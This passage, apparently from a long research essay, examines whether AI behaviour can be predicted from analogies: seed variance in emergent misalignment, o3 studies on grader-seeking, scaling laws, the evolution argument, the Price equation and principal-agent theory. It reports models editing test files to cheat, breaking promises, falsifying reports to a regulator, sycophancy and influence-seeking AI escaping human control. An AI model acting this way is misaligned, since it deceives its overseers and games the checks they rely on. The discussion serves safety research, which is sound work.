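Of the 24 runs, seven had a significant effect and 17 did not. The uniformity given only the fine-tuning procedure is the chance that any two runs agree, which is about 0.57. Adding the identity of the model raises it to 0.75, because nine of the 12 models gave the same result with both seeds. Which model was fine-tuned is therefore clearly relevant to the outcome but doesn't determine it.

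These figures probably overstate the effect of the seed. A yes-or-no verdict depends on a cut-off. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counts as unaffected with a difference of 1.34 points, while Qwen3-235B counts as affected with 1.02. All five models in the upper rows moved in the same direction with both seeds. Still, the effect roughly doubled from one seed to the other for Llama-3.1-70B and tripled for Qwen3-30B-Base.

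The amount of fine-tuning also mattered. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. Qwen3-235B stayed aligned until step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other. A determinant that includes the model and the data but not the number of steps is too coarse to determine whether the model is misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence on the other side. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that had learned the task equally well but was better aligned, and found no convincing case. They could also partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. The side effects may therefore be fairly predictable from the starting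 model and the training loss. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's findings, since most of the models they stopped early had not quite finished learning the task.

### Stages of a single training run

Two models can also share their architecture, pretraining and seed and differ only in how long they were trained with reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compared four stages of the run that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without the safety training that OpenAI normally adds.

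They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader rewarded. Observing its behaviour during training can't answer this, because the two aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
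2. They wrote a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

A model that cares only about what its developers want should be more honest in the first case than in the second, while a model that follows the grader should be more honest in the second. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

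| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than either rate alone, because documents that discuss honesty at such length may have made both copies more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

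Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. For each of the four stages, they fine-tuned 36 models to compare the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in pairs. On average across 14 kinds of programming task, the preference for the grader grew during training, while the balance between the other three changed comparatively little. But the evidence for growth was mixed on two of the four kinds of task they examined most closely.

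All of this comes from one run of one model, as Højmark and colleagues stress. That is enough to refute the rule that architecture, pretraining and objective determine how a model responds to beliefs about its grader, but not to establish that more reinforcement learning always has this effect.

The same study compares two families of models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on programming tasks graded by unit tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. In a test of programming style, the shift in favour of the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The same kind of training therefore produced the same trick in both models, but a much stronger general tendency to favour the grader's preference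 in gpt-oss-120b. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because the fictional documents were about OpenAI and may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

### Scaling laws

The best example of determination in AI is the loss. For a given architecture, data source and training method, the size of the model and the amount of data determine the loss almost exactly. Researchers showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably as they scale over many orders of magnitude, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes similar scaling laws that others soon found in many other domains.

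Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. They fitted this formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs. E, estimated at 1.03, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The rest of the loss shrinks as N and D grow. If developers divide their computing power between N and D in the best way, using ten times as much reduces the loss above E by about 18%.

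The researchers estimated the constants from only the five smaller sizes, then predicted the loss of the largest model with a typical error of 0.0056. An older formula, which treats the effects of size and data as separate, had a typical error of 0.0174.

This meets Russell's external evidence requirement, because the evidence that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with this recipe will reach a certain loss comes from models of other sizes. The researchers kept the large model back as a test. The population, determinant and outcome are also clear, since every model in the study has a size, an amount of data and a loss on the same held-out text.

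A fitted scaling law is stronger than a determination rule. Like the equation in the Reynolds analogy, it specifies *how* the outcome depends on the determinant, so applying it requires no source case. The determination rule, in Davies and Russell's sense, is only that two runs with the same recipe, size and data reach the same loss. A company planning its largest model yet has no earlier run that matches it, so that rule would be of little use, but the fitted law is valuable because it predicts the loss at sizes nobody has tried.

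Changing the seed usually makes little difference to training. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers. But exceptions can be large. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs that used the same ordinary recipe and differed only in their starting values and the order of the data. Five reached a perplexity (another way to express the loss, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

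Training programs report the loss throughout training, so a developer would notice such a failure and could restart the run. But nobody could tell from the loss that one of McCoy's 100 models scored 0% on swapped sentences and another 66%. Exceptions to a rule about loss are therefore much easier to find and exclude than exceptions to a rule about behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

### When the recipe changes

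*Predictable Scale* (2025) makes the condition explicit. Its formula gives the loss for a particular model family and data recipe, and assumes appropriate settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. A different recipe requires new estimates of the constants.

Ajroldi and colleagues report that the exponents in different studies vary substantially and that results transfer poorly between settings. They give formulas from several studies for the best learning rate. For a model ten times larger trained on the same amount of data, their own formula lowers the rate to 38% of its previous value, compared with 44% for the formula by Tomer Porian and others and 19% for the one by Houyi Li and others. Ajroldi and colleagues also warn that their law has been shown to work only over roughly one order of magnitude beyond the data.

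Over longer periods, changes in recipe are too large to ignore. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model from 2026 needs about one thirty-sixth of the computing power that an equally capable model needed in 2024. Computing power alone therefore doesn't determine capability, although it may come close to doing so among models that share a recipe.

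*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a fixed correction for each year would repair the rule. Two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the paper reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing power. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both bring larger gains when developers use more computing power, so a small experiment can make a new recipe look only slightly better than an old one when it would be far better at full scale.

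Recent data from OpenAI show how abruptly a trend can end. The company published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later fall. The dates and losses don't show how much of the change came from new methods and how much from larger models or more data, so they can't show whether a scaling law failed or OpenAI moved further along one.

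Some relationships hold across more changes than others. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on another followed the same type of curve across many architectures and training settings. The paper's subtitle, "Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws", is a determination claim, and is coarser than the claim that the whole recipe matters.

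### Which outcomes training fixes

A training recipe most reliably determines the loss it is designed to reduce. Every run with a given recipe adjusts its parameters to reduce the same loss on the same kind of text, and the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so small differences between runs mostly cancel out. This gives us a reason, beyond the results of past runs, to expect the next run to end with a similar loss. The same reasoning applies to average accuracy on new examples of a familiar kind.

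No such mechanism applies to cases that the training data leave open. A model can learn to judge ordinary sentence pairs by their grammar or by their shared words and get nearly the same score. It can also score nearly the same whether it learns to please its grader or its developers. The recipe is relevant to which of these a model learns but doesn't determine it. The pretraining loss doesn't determine it either. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. All four stages of o3 came from the same pretrained model and so had the same pretraining loss, but the early and late stages responded very differently to beliefs about the grader.

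Some outcomes may move from the second group to the first as models get larger. The larger Qwen model learned to answer multiple-choice questions on every run, and in the study of insecure code, the only two models with a consistent effect were among the largest. Relying on this pattern would be rash, because hardly anyone can afford to train a leading model several times with different seeds. Until someone does, a developer who wants to know how a new model behaves in situations its training left open has to test that model, because another model trained with the same recipe provides only weak evidence.

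## Evolution as the source case

People who want to predict the goals of future AI systems have often argued from another product of selection, the human species.

### The argument and its premises

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument its best-known technical form. A training program searches through possible parameters for ones that score well on an objective. The trained model may also search through possible plans, comparing them by a standard of its own, and this standard need not match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer. They illustrate the idea with evolution, and many people have since turned the illustration into an argument:

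1. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that left many copies of their genes, either through their own offspring or through relatives.
2. Humans pursue other things, such as food, friendship and sex. Many use contraception or decide not to have children.
3. A training program also favours whatever scores well on an objective.
4. Therefore, a trained AI system will pursue something other than its training objective.

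Humans are the source and trained AI is the target. Both were selected for their score on an objective, and the projected property is that they pursue something other than that objective.

Hubinger and colleagues don't base their case on this argument. In a footnote, they call evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more on the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that most people don't care about genetic fitness "in the deep sense", but about proxies such as friendship, love and children.

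A forum post from early 2026, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, disputes the second premise. It points out that organisms don't fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, although doing so would take few resources. Selection favours the spread of heritable traits, not of molecules, and most people want there to be future people who resemble them. One reader replied that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether they count as pursuing fitness is a matter of interpretation.

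The dispute shows that "pursues" needs a definition. One reasonable test is what people do when they can have the proxy for an objective without the objective. Contraception allows sex without reproduction, and a great many people choose that. By this test, the second premise is true of most people, at least for much of their lives.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that selection for an objective always produces something that pursues that objective. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and no determination rule is needed because the claim covers everything that selection produces, including humans. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this use of evolution but no stronger one.

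The counterexample shows only that the mismatch is possible, not how often it occurs or whether it will occur in a given AI system.

There are also exceptions much closer to AI. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Hubinger and colleagues explain how this can happen with an imaginary agent that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the red objects.

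A commenter on the 2026 post therefore drops evolution from the argument and says that a low loss is a poor guide to what a system will do in unfamiliar situations. The BERT runs and the coin agent support this claim at least as well as the example of contraception does.

### Two simple rules

A determination rule becomes necessary when someone concludes that AI *will* pursue something other than its objective. The simplest candidate is a decision rule:

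*Either everything that selection on an objective produces pursues that objective, or nothing does.*

Humans are a counterexample to the first half, so the second half must be true, and it applies to AI. Anyone who argues directly from "humans don't pursue what selection favoured" to "AI won't either" needs a premise at least this strong.

If we read "selection" broadly, humans and AI systems share the determinant, as do many other things, but the rule is very probably false. Shepherds bred dogs to herd, and many sheepdogs herd eagerly without training, but no cow tries to give more milk, although farmers bred cows for their milk yield. One could object that shepherds wanted dogs that would move sheep to a chosen place, while a young sheepdog may herd ducks or children. Whether the dog pursues the breeder's objective then depends on how precisely we describe that objective, and the same will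 be true of AI.

Organisms without goals cause a different problem. Hubinger and colleagues note that plants aren't trying to achieve anything. The forum discussion of *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* adds that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. A tree pursues neither fitness nor anything else. If the projected property is "pursues something other than the objective", humans have it and trees lack it, so a decision rule about that property is false even when applied only to natural selection.

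Simulated evolution often has the same limitation. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed, and some became tall towers that fell over. These creatures met the objective in an unexpected way, but they had no goals.

A defender can reply that trees are beside the point, because the worry is about AI systems that make plans. This suggests a narrower rule:

*Either every planner that selection on an objective produces pursues that objective, or none does.*

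Other animals that seem to plan, such as chimpanzees and crows, plan to get food, not to spread their genes. But the same process of selection produced both them and humans, so as evidence about selection processes in general, all animals together are close to a sample of one. A sample of one would be compatible with up to 95% of such processes being exceptions.

Further instances have to come from AI, where the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 strongly favoured whatever its grader rewarded, which is close to pursuing what training selected for. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. If the late o3 counts as a planner that pursues its training objective, it refutes the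 narrower rule, because humans are planners that don't pursue theirs.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a theoretical reason to expect more cases like o3. Reward is a simple goal, and a model that seeks it doesn't need to work out how a high score would serve some other aim. Selection could therefore produce AI systems that differ from humans in the very property that the evolution argument projects from humans to AI.

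### Differences that may matter

Hubinger and colleagues explain why evolution gave humans proxies for spreading their genes. A child who dislikes pain has a simple reason to avoid stubbing a toe, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also had no way to discover DNA from what they saw and heard, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn concept of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues remark that machine learning seems to differ on this point.

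Language models differ from early humans in this respect because they learn from text that describes training, rewards and graders. The o3 experiments show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change what it does. But the point about saving effort may still apply to AI when the objective is hard to compute and a proxy is easy.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, objects to how the argument pairs the two processes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Byrnes instead compares evolution to the engineers, the human genome to the code they write, learning during a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model. People who accept this comparison should look at how humans acquire values as they grow up, not at how the species evolved.

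Byrnes defines the evolution analogy by three features:

- An automated search finds the algorithm that does the thinking.
- The search does most of the design work, so engineers don't understand the result.
- The finished algorithm works without the search still running.

Byrnes expected that AGI would lack at least one of these, partly because humans had designed every successful learning algorithm. Today's language models fit the analogy better than this forecast suggests. Engineers design the architecture and the training procedure, but training finds the parameters, which nobody fully understands. A finished model can also answer questions while its parameters stay fixed. Byrnes adds that giving a system the intended goals is very difficult under either comparison, so choosing the other one doesn't make AI safe.

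A related objection is that selection can specify only so much about a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't set them individually. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably make every adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever happened to them while growing up. Training adjusts the model's parameters directly, so evolution's failure is very weak evidence that training will fail too. I find this persuasive but incomplete, because the coin agent's parameters were also adjusted directly and it still learned the wrong thing.

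*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) discusses a different projection from the same source. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly start growing much faster than training alone could improve them, as human abilities grew much faster than evolution could improve brains. Pope attributes the human jump to causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes which traits the next generation inherits. Humans escaped this bottleneck once they could pass on knowledge through culture. AI training has no such bottleneck, because each step builds on the parameters that earlier steps produced.

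*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, since the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from a class of similar cases. This objection is fair against a complete ban. But if a known mechanism produced an outcome in the source and the target lacks that mechanism, the analogy no longer supports projecting that outcome onto the target.

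Kaj Sotala objected in 2023 that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not itself selected for. Where sugar is scarce, selection favours a taste for sweet food. Humans do pursue sweet food, so on this description they pursue what selection favoured, and the second premise is false. The practical worry remains, because people kept their taste for sugar when it became plentiful and harmful, and a model may likewise keep a habit that earned reward in training after it stops being useful.

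The next table compares early humans with language models trained by reinforcement learning:

| Possible determinant | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What selection changes | A genome, which builds a brain that then learns | The model's parameters |
| Whether the system could know the objective during selection | No | Often, at least roughly |
| What becomes of the things a system learns | Mostly lost at death, except through culture | Kept in the parameters |
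| Whether it later meets conditions that selection did not cover | Yes | Yes |

A third candidate rule includes all four rows in the determinant. It is more likely to be true than the first two, but humans and language models match only in the last row, so it implies nothing about AI. A defender of the analogy could leave out the first three rows by showing that they make no difference to the outcome. That would require experiments on systems that differ in those three rows. Most such systems are AI models, so the experiments would be better evidence about AI than the human case.

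*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this point with an example about wars. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which may be a sensible starting point for guessing how many the next war will have. But it would be absurd to use that figure to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, when there is direct evidence.

*The Selfish Machine* considers projecting other human traits, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, onto AI systems. Natural selection tends to produce these traits because it is intensely competitive. But developers choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders choose animals, and they can select for docility. The paper's comparison with domestication seems better than its comparison with wild animals as long as people control the selection. It would stop applying to AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

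### Neuroevolution and gradient descent

All these rules were guesses based on instances. With a mathematical link between evolution and training, we could derive a rule instead. The link would also answer the simple objection that nobody trains AI by evolution.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a link between one kind of simulated evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Neuroevolution changes a network's weights, which are its main parameters, by small random amounts and tends to keep the changes that reduce the loss. Gradient descent calculates which small change reduces the loss fastest and makes that change. Neuroevolution's random changes go in every direction, but those that increase the loss are mostly rejected, so the accepted changes move the weights, on average, in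 a direction that reduces the loss.

Whitelam and colleagues showed that, in the limit of very small mutations, neuroevolution is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise. Averaging over many independent runs cancels the noise, leaving gradient descent. Simulations with larger mutations showed the same correspondence in shallow and deep networks.

This is close to a determination rule that covers both methods. If two networks have the same architecture, starting weights and loss function, their weights follow the same path on average, whether mutation or calculus is used to change them. The use of mutation instead of calculus therefore does not by itself block a projection.

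But the result can't justify inferences from humans to networks. It concerns mutations to a network's weights, while mutations in our ancestors changed genomes, and the objective was different too. The average also hides differences between runs. If half the runs produced a coin-seeker and the other half an agent that always moves right, the average path would not show which the next run will produce.

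### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for the reinforcement learning of language models:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

- T is the average level of a trait, such as flattery, across the model's answers, and ΔT is its change in one training step.
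- s is the amount of the trait in a particular answer.
- ω (omega) is the factor by which the step changes the probability of that answer.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.
- Δs is the change in the score of the same answer, and E means the average over all answers.

The first term is called selection and the second transmission. The step doesn't change how flattering an answer is, so for traits like this Δs is zero and only the selection term remains.

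Suppose 40% of a model's answers are flattering and one step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the other answers become about 0.87 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 48%, and the covariance is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, which equals the increase.

The proof's main assumption is that an answer with zero probability before the step still has zero probability after it. The rest follows from the definitions, so the equation applies to birds as well as to language models. If two populations have the same selection and transmission terms, their average trait changes by the same amount.

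This determination rule is true of a population that includes both evolution and AI, but it doesn't help the evolution argument. The two terms for a language model are enough to calculate the change without looking at any animal, and nobody can get those terms from an animal. The rule also has the wrong outcome, because a change in the average level of a trait is not a goal.

The equation does explain how training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They first simulated it with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's quality, and they controlled the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no answer had the trait to begin with, it could not spread.

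They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about what another person had suggested, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they tested whether the model chose a wrong answer more often when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Over 100 training steps, the changes calculated from the Price equation closely tracked the measured ones.

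The calculation uses the model's probabilities before and after each step. The experiment therefore confirms that the researchers can estimate the terms accurately from samples, but not that they can forecast the change before training.

Soubki and colleagues illustrate hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. They say the long tail indicates fitness but doesn't cause it. The example is awkward, because in the 1982 study they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails mated more successfully.

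Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write natural selection and many learning algorithms in one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters. The force f is the push towards better performance, and the metric M rescales that push in different directions. The bias b covers other systematic influences, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ (xi) is noise. Gradient descent, Newton's method and natural selection are special cases with different choices of the four terms.

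Human evolution and the training of a language model share the form described by Frank's law, but processes with the same form can have very different results. Two processes match in the determinant only if they have the same terms at every step and start from the same parameters, and these two do not.

### Forecasting which traits will spread

A forecast needs an assumption about which answers will become more likely. In biology, the replicator equation provides one:

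dp/dt = p(f − f̄)

A type's share p grows in proportion to how far its fitness f exceeds the population's average fitness f̄. A type with a 10% advantage grows at the same percentage rate whether it makes up 2% or 0.2% of the population, as long as the average stays the same.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage, which is positive if it scored better than the group's average. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of the answers and has a mean advantage Ā, its log-weight, which is the logarithm of its relative weight in the model's choices, changes in each batch by:

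Δθ = κη · π · Ā

κη is a single constant for the training recipe. The researchers estimated it from one run and reused it for others, in a comparison that covers 318 runs. The starting model already gave some indication of how it would behave after training, but the forecasts were more accurate when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with its advantage under the reward.

The factor π makes this different from the standard replicator equation used in biology. Suppose two behaviours have the same advantage, but one occurs in 20% of answers and the other in 2%. The log-weight of the common one grows ten times as fast, whereas in the replicator equation both would grow at the same percentage rate. A biologist's intuition about how quickly a rare but useful trait spreads could therefore be badly wrong for a model trained this way.

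*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning can make a model rely on too few strategies, and derives a version of the equation with random fluctuations. The derivation groups solutions into strategies according to the model's initial parameters and keeps these groups fixed during training. Both equations describe how the frequencies of behaviours change, but not the goal behind a behaviour.

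Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, comes closest to connecting these dynamics with goals. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which the researchers verified on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The paper predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

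Suppose training is divided equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one can earn a reward in at most a tenth of the attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can earn one in all ten environments. *Physics of RL* found the same tendency in a toy model, where enough variety in the training allowed reward-seeking to dominate by the end even when it was very unlikely at the start.

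This prediction about AI is based on how AI is trained and does not rely on a human case. It also concerns how common reward-seeking becomes, which depends on what else the model might learn. A model that follows its developers' intentions would also do well in all ten environments, as long as the graders reward what the developers want.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* covers such ties. In this model, a motivation becomes more common to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it selected. If two motivations lead to the same behaviour throughout training, selection can't favour either, and the outcome depends on which was initially more likely. That could be one reason o3 came to favour its grader and Olmo did not, although the two models also differed in data, size and amount of reinforcement learning.

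## Firms and humans as source cases

Companies, like training programs, often reward a measure that only approximates what they want. The US government ranks airlines by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. An airline can improve its rank by bringing a flight in 14 minutes late instead of 16, but not by cutting a delay from two hours to one. In 1995, Continental Airlines introduced an employee bonus for on-time performance. A research summary by the American Economic Association shows that Continental's delays bunched at the threshold after the bonus was introduced but not before.

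Some people infer from such cases that an AI system trained on a measurable proxy will end up serving the proxy, as an organization rewarded on one does. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect measure of a goal, a pressure arises that tends to make the measure worse. They call the result proxy failure and discuss examples from neuroscience, economics and ecology, but they add that the failure is often only partial. Their mechanism therefore supports the conclusion that AI systems trained on proxies are subject to this pressure, but not a conclusion about how much it will affect any system's behavior.

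### Induced and deduced rules

Evidence from airlines contradicts the simplest rule that could support an inference from companies to AI, which is that either every organization ranked on a proxy games it or none does. *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2015) found that airlines responded differently to the on-time ranking, and that the differences correlated with the companies' internal characteristics. The ten major airlines all faced the same ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine gaming, even within one industry. The evidence fits a narrower rule, that the ranking and an airline's internal practices, such as staff bonuses, together determine its response, though a correlation gives this rule only partial support. The narrower rule doesn't cover AI systems, because they have no staff to receive bonuses.

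Principal–agent theory, the part of economics that deals with delegation, offers a different kind of support. An economist starts with premises about what a person wants, can do and gets paid for, and deduces how that person will behave. Like other rules derived from a mechanism, the conclusion holds wherever the premises do. Researchers can therefore extend it to AI systems by checking that the premises hold for them, without having to sample such systems.

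However, if the premises are true of an AI system, the company fails the non-redundancy test and serves only as an illustration or as evidence that the theory predicts well.

### A worker with two tasks

In the theory, the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even though they could measure output and pay for it. Their leading example is a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

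Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between tasks. Working T hours costs her the equivalent of (T − 40)²/2 dollars in effort or boredom. If she spends x hours preparing students for tests and y hours on creative thinking, the week is worth 50√(xy) dollars to the school, so it is worth nothing if she spends no time on one of the tasks.

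On a fixed salary, the teacher is willing to divide her time as the school asks. The school then offers a bonus that comes to $5 for each hour of test preparation. An hour of creative teaching tires her as much and earns nothing extra, so she drops it. She keeps adding hours of test preparation until avoiding another hour is worth $5 to her, which happens at 45 hours.

| Pay | Test preparation | Creative thinking | Value to the school |
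|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 hours | 20 hours | $1,000 |
| Salary and bonus | 45 hours | 0 hours | $0 |

The teacher works harder and her students' scores go up, but the school loses everything it valued. A one-cent bonus would also have made her abandon creative teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best contract has no bonus, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

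The example is extreme because the two tasks compete for the same hours and tire her equally. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for milder cases. If the tests measure her work exactly and she does some of both tasks, the best bonus per hour is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what one more hour of test preparation and of creative teaching are worth to the school. C₁₂ is how much an hour of test preparation raises the cost to her of the next hour of creative teaching, and C₂₂ is how much an hour of creative teaching raises it. If an hour of either is worth $10, the best bonus varies as follows:

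| Effect of test preparation on the cost of creative teaching | C₁₂ / C₂₂ | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it as much as creative teaching itself does | 1 | $0 |
| Raises it half as much | 0.5 | $5 |
| Has no effect | 0 | $10 |
| Lowers it by half as much | −0.5 | $15 |

In the last row the tasks are complements, perhaps because students who know the basics are easier to teach creatively. Rewarding the measured task then helps the unmeasured one. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these effects to interactions between different qualities of an AI system's output. Training a model to pass programming tests might also teach it to explain programs clearly, or to edit the tests. We can't predict which from the theory, because C₁₂ is one of its inputs. So rewarding an agent on one of two tasks doesn't determine whether the other task suffers, for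 teachers or for models.

### Reward functions as contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) worked out the comparison with AI in detail in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They treat a reward function as a contract between a designer and a machine. Contracts leave things out because nobody can think of every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify everything. Designers misspecify rewards for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program went round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race.

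They infer from the two-task model that a self-driving car may drive better overall with a weaker reward for speed, just as a teacher may teach better on a fixed salary. Arriving quickly is fairly easy to reward, but letting other drivers in is hard to reward.

The premise that an agent brings her own preferences to the job fits AI badly. A bonus changes what the teacher earns but not what she likes, whereas training changes the model itself. A designer could in principle give the model the designer's own goal, and it would then need no incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict of interest arises as soon as the reward a system pursues differs from what people value, whether or not the system is clever enough to scheme. This seems right for a system that pursues its reward, but a trained model may not. The coin agent, for example, learned to run right instead.

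They also describe a case in which a human and a robot behave differently although their written contracts match. Both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room, and neither contract mentions vases. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the human walks around it. She could lose her job or her reputation, or simply feel ashamed, so her contract has implied terms that the robot's lacks. A rule for inferring a machine's conduct from a worker's would have to include these influences in the determinant, and the two cases would then no longer match.

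### What the agency literature leaves out

Paul Christiano described a future in which influence-seeking AI systems become entrenched and people eventually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used principal–agent theory to argue for optimism, objecting that Christiano's scenario does not fit the large literature on agency failures. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong answered that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems.

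Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked into the dispute and consulted several economists. They concluded that the literature doesn't refute Christiano's scenario and has little bearing on it. Economists measure agency rents, the gains an agent makes at the principal's expense by doing the job badly or on better terms than necessary. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer, that loss doesn't count as a rent. Much of the harm Christiano feared would likewise come after the job was done.

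The premises of the models also cause trouble:

- Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. People who worry about accidents with advanced AI fear exactly the actions that nobody thought of.
- Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.
- Most of the models assume that a court will enforce the contract.
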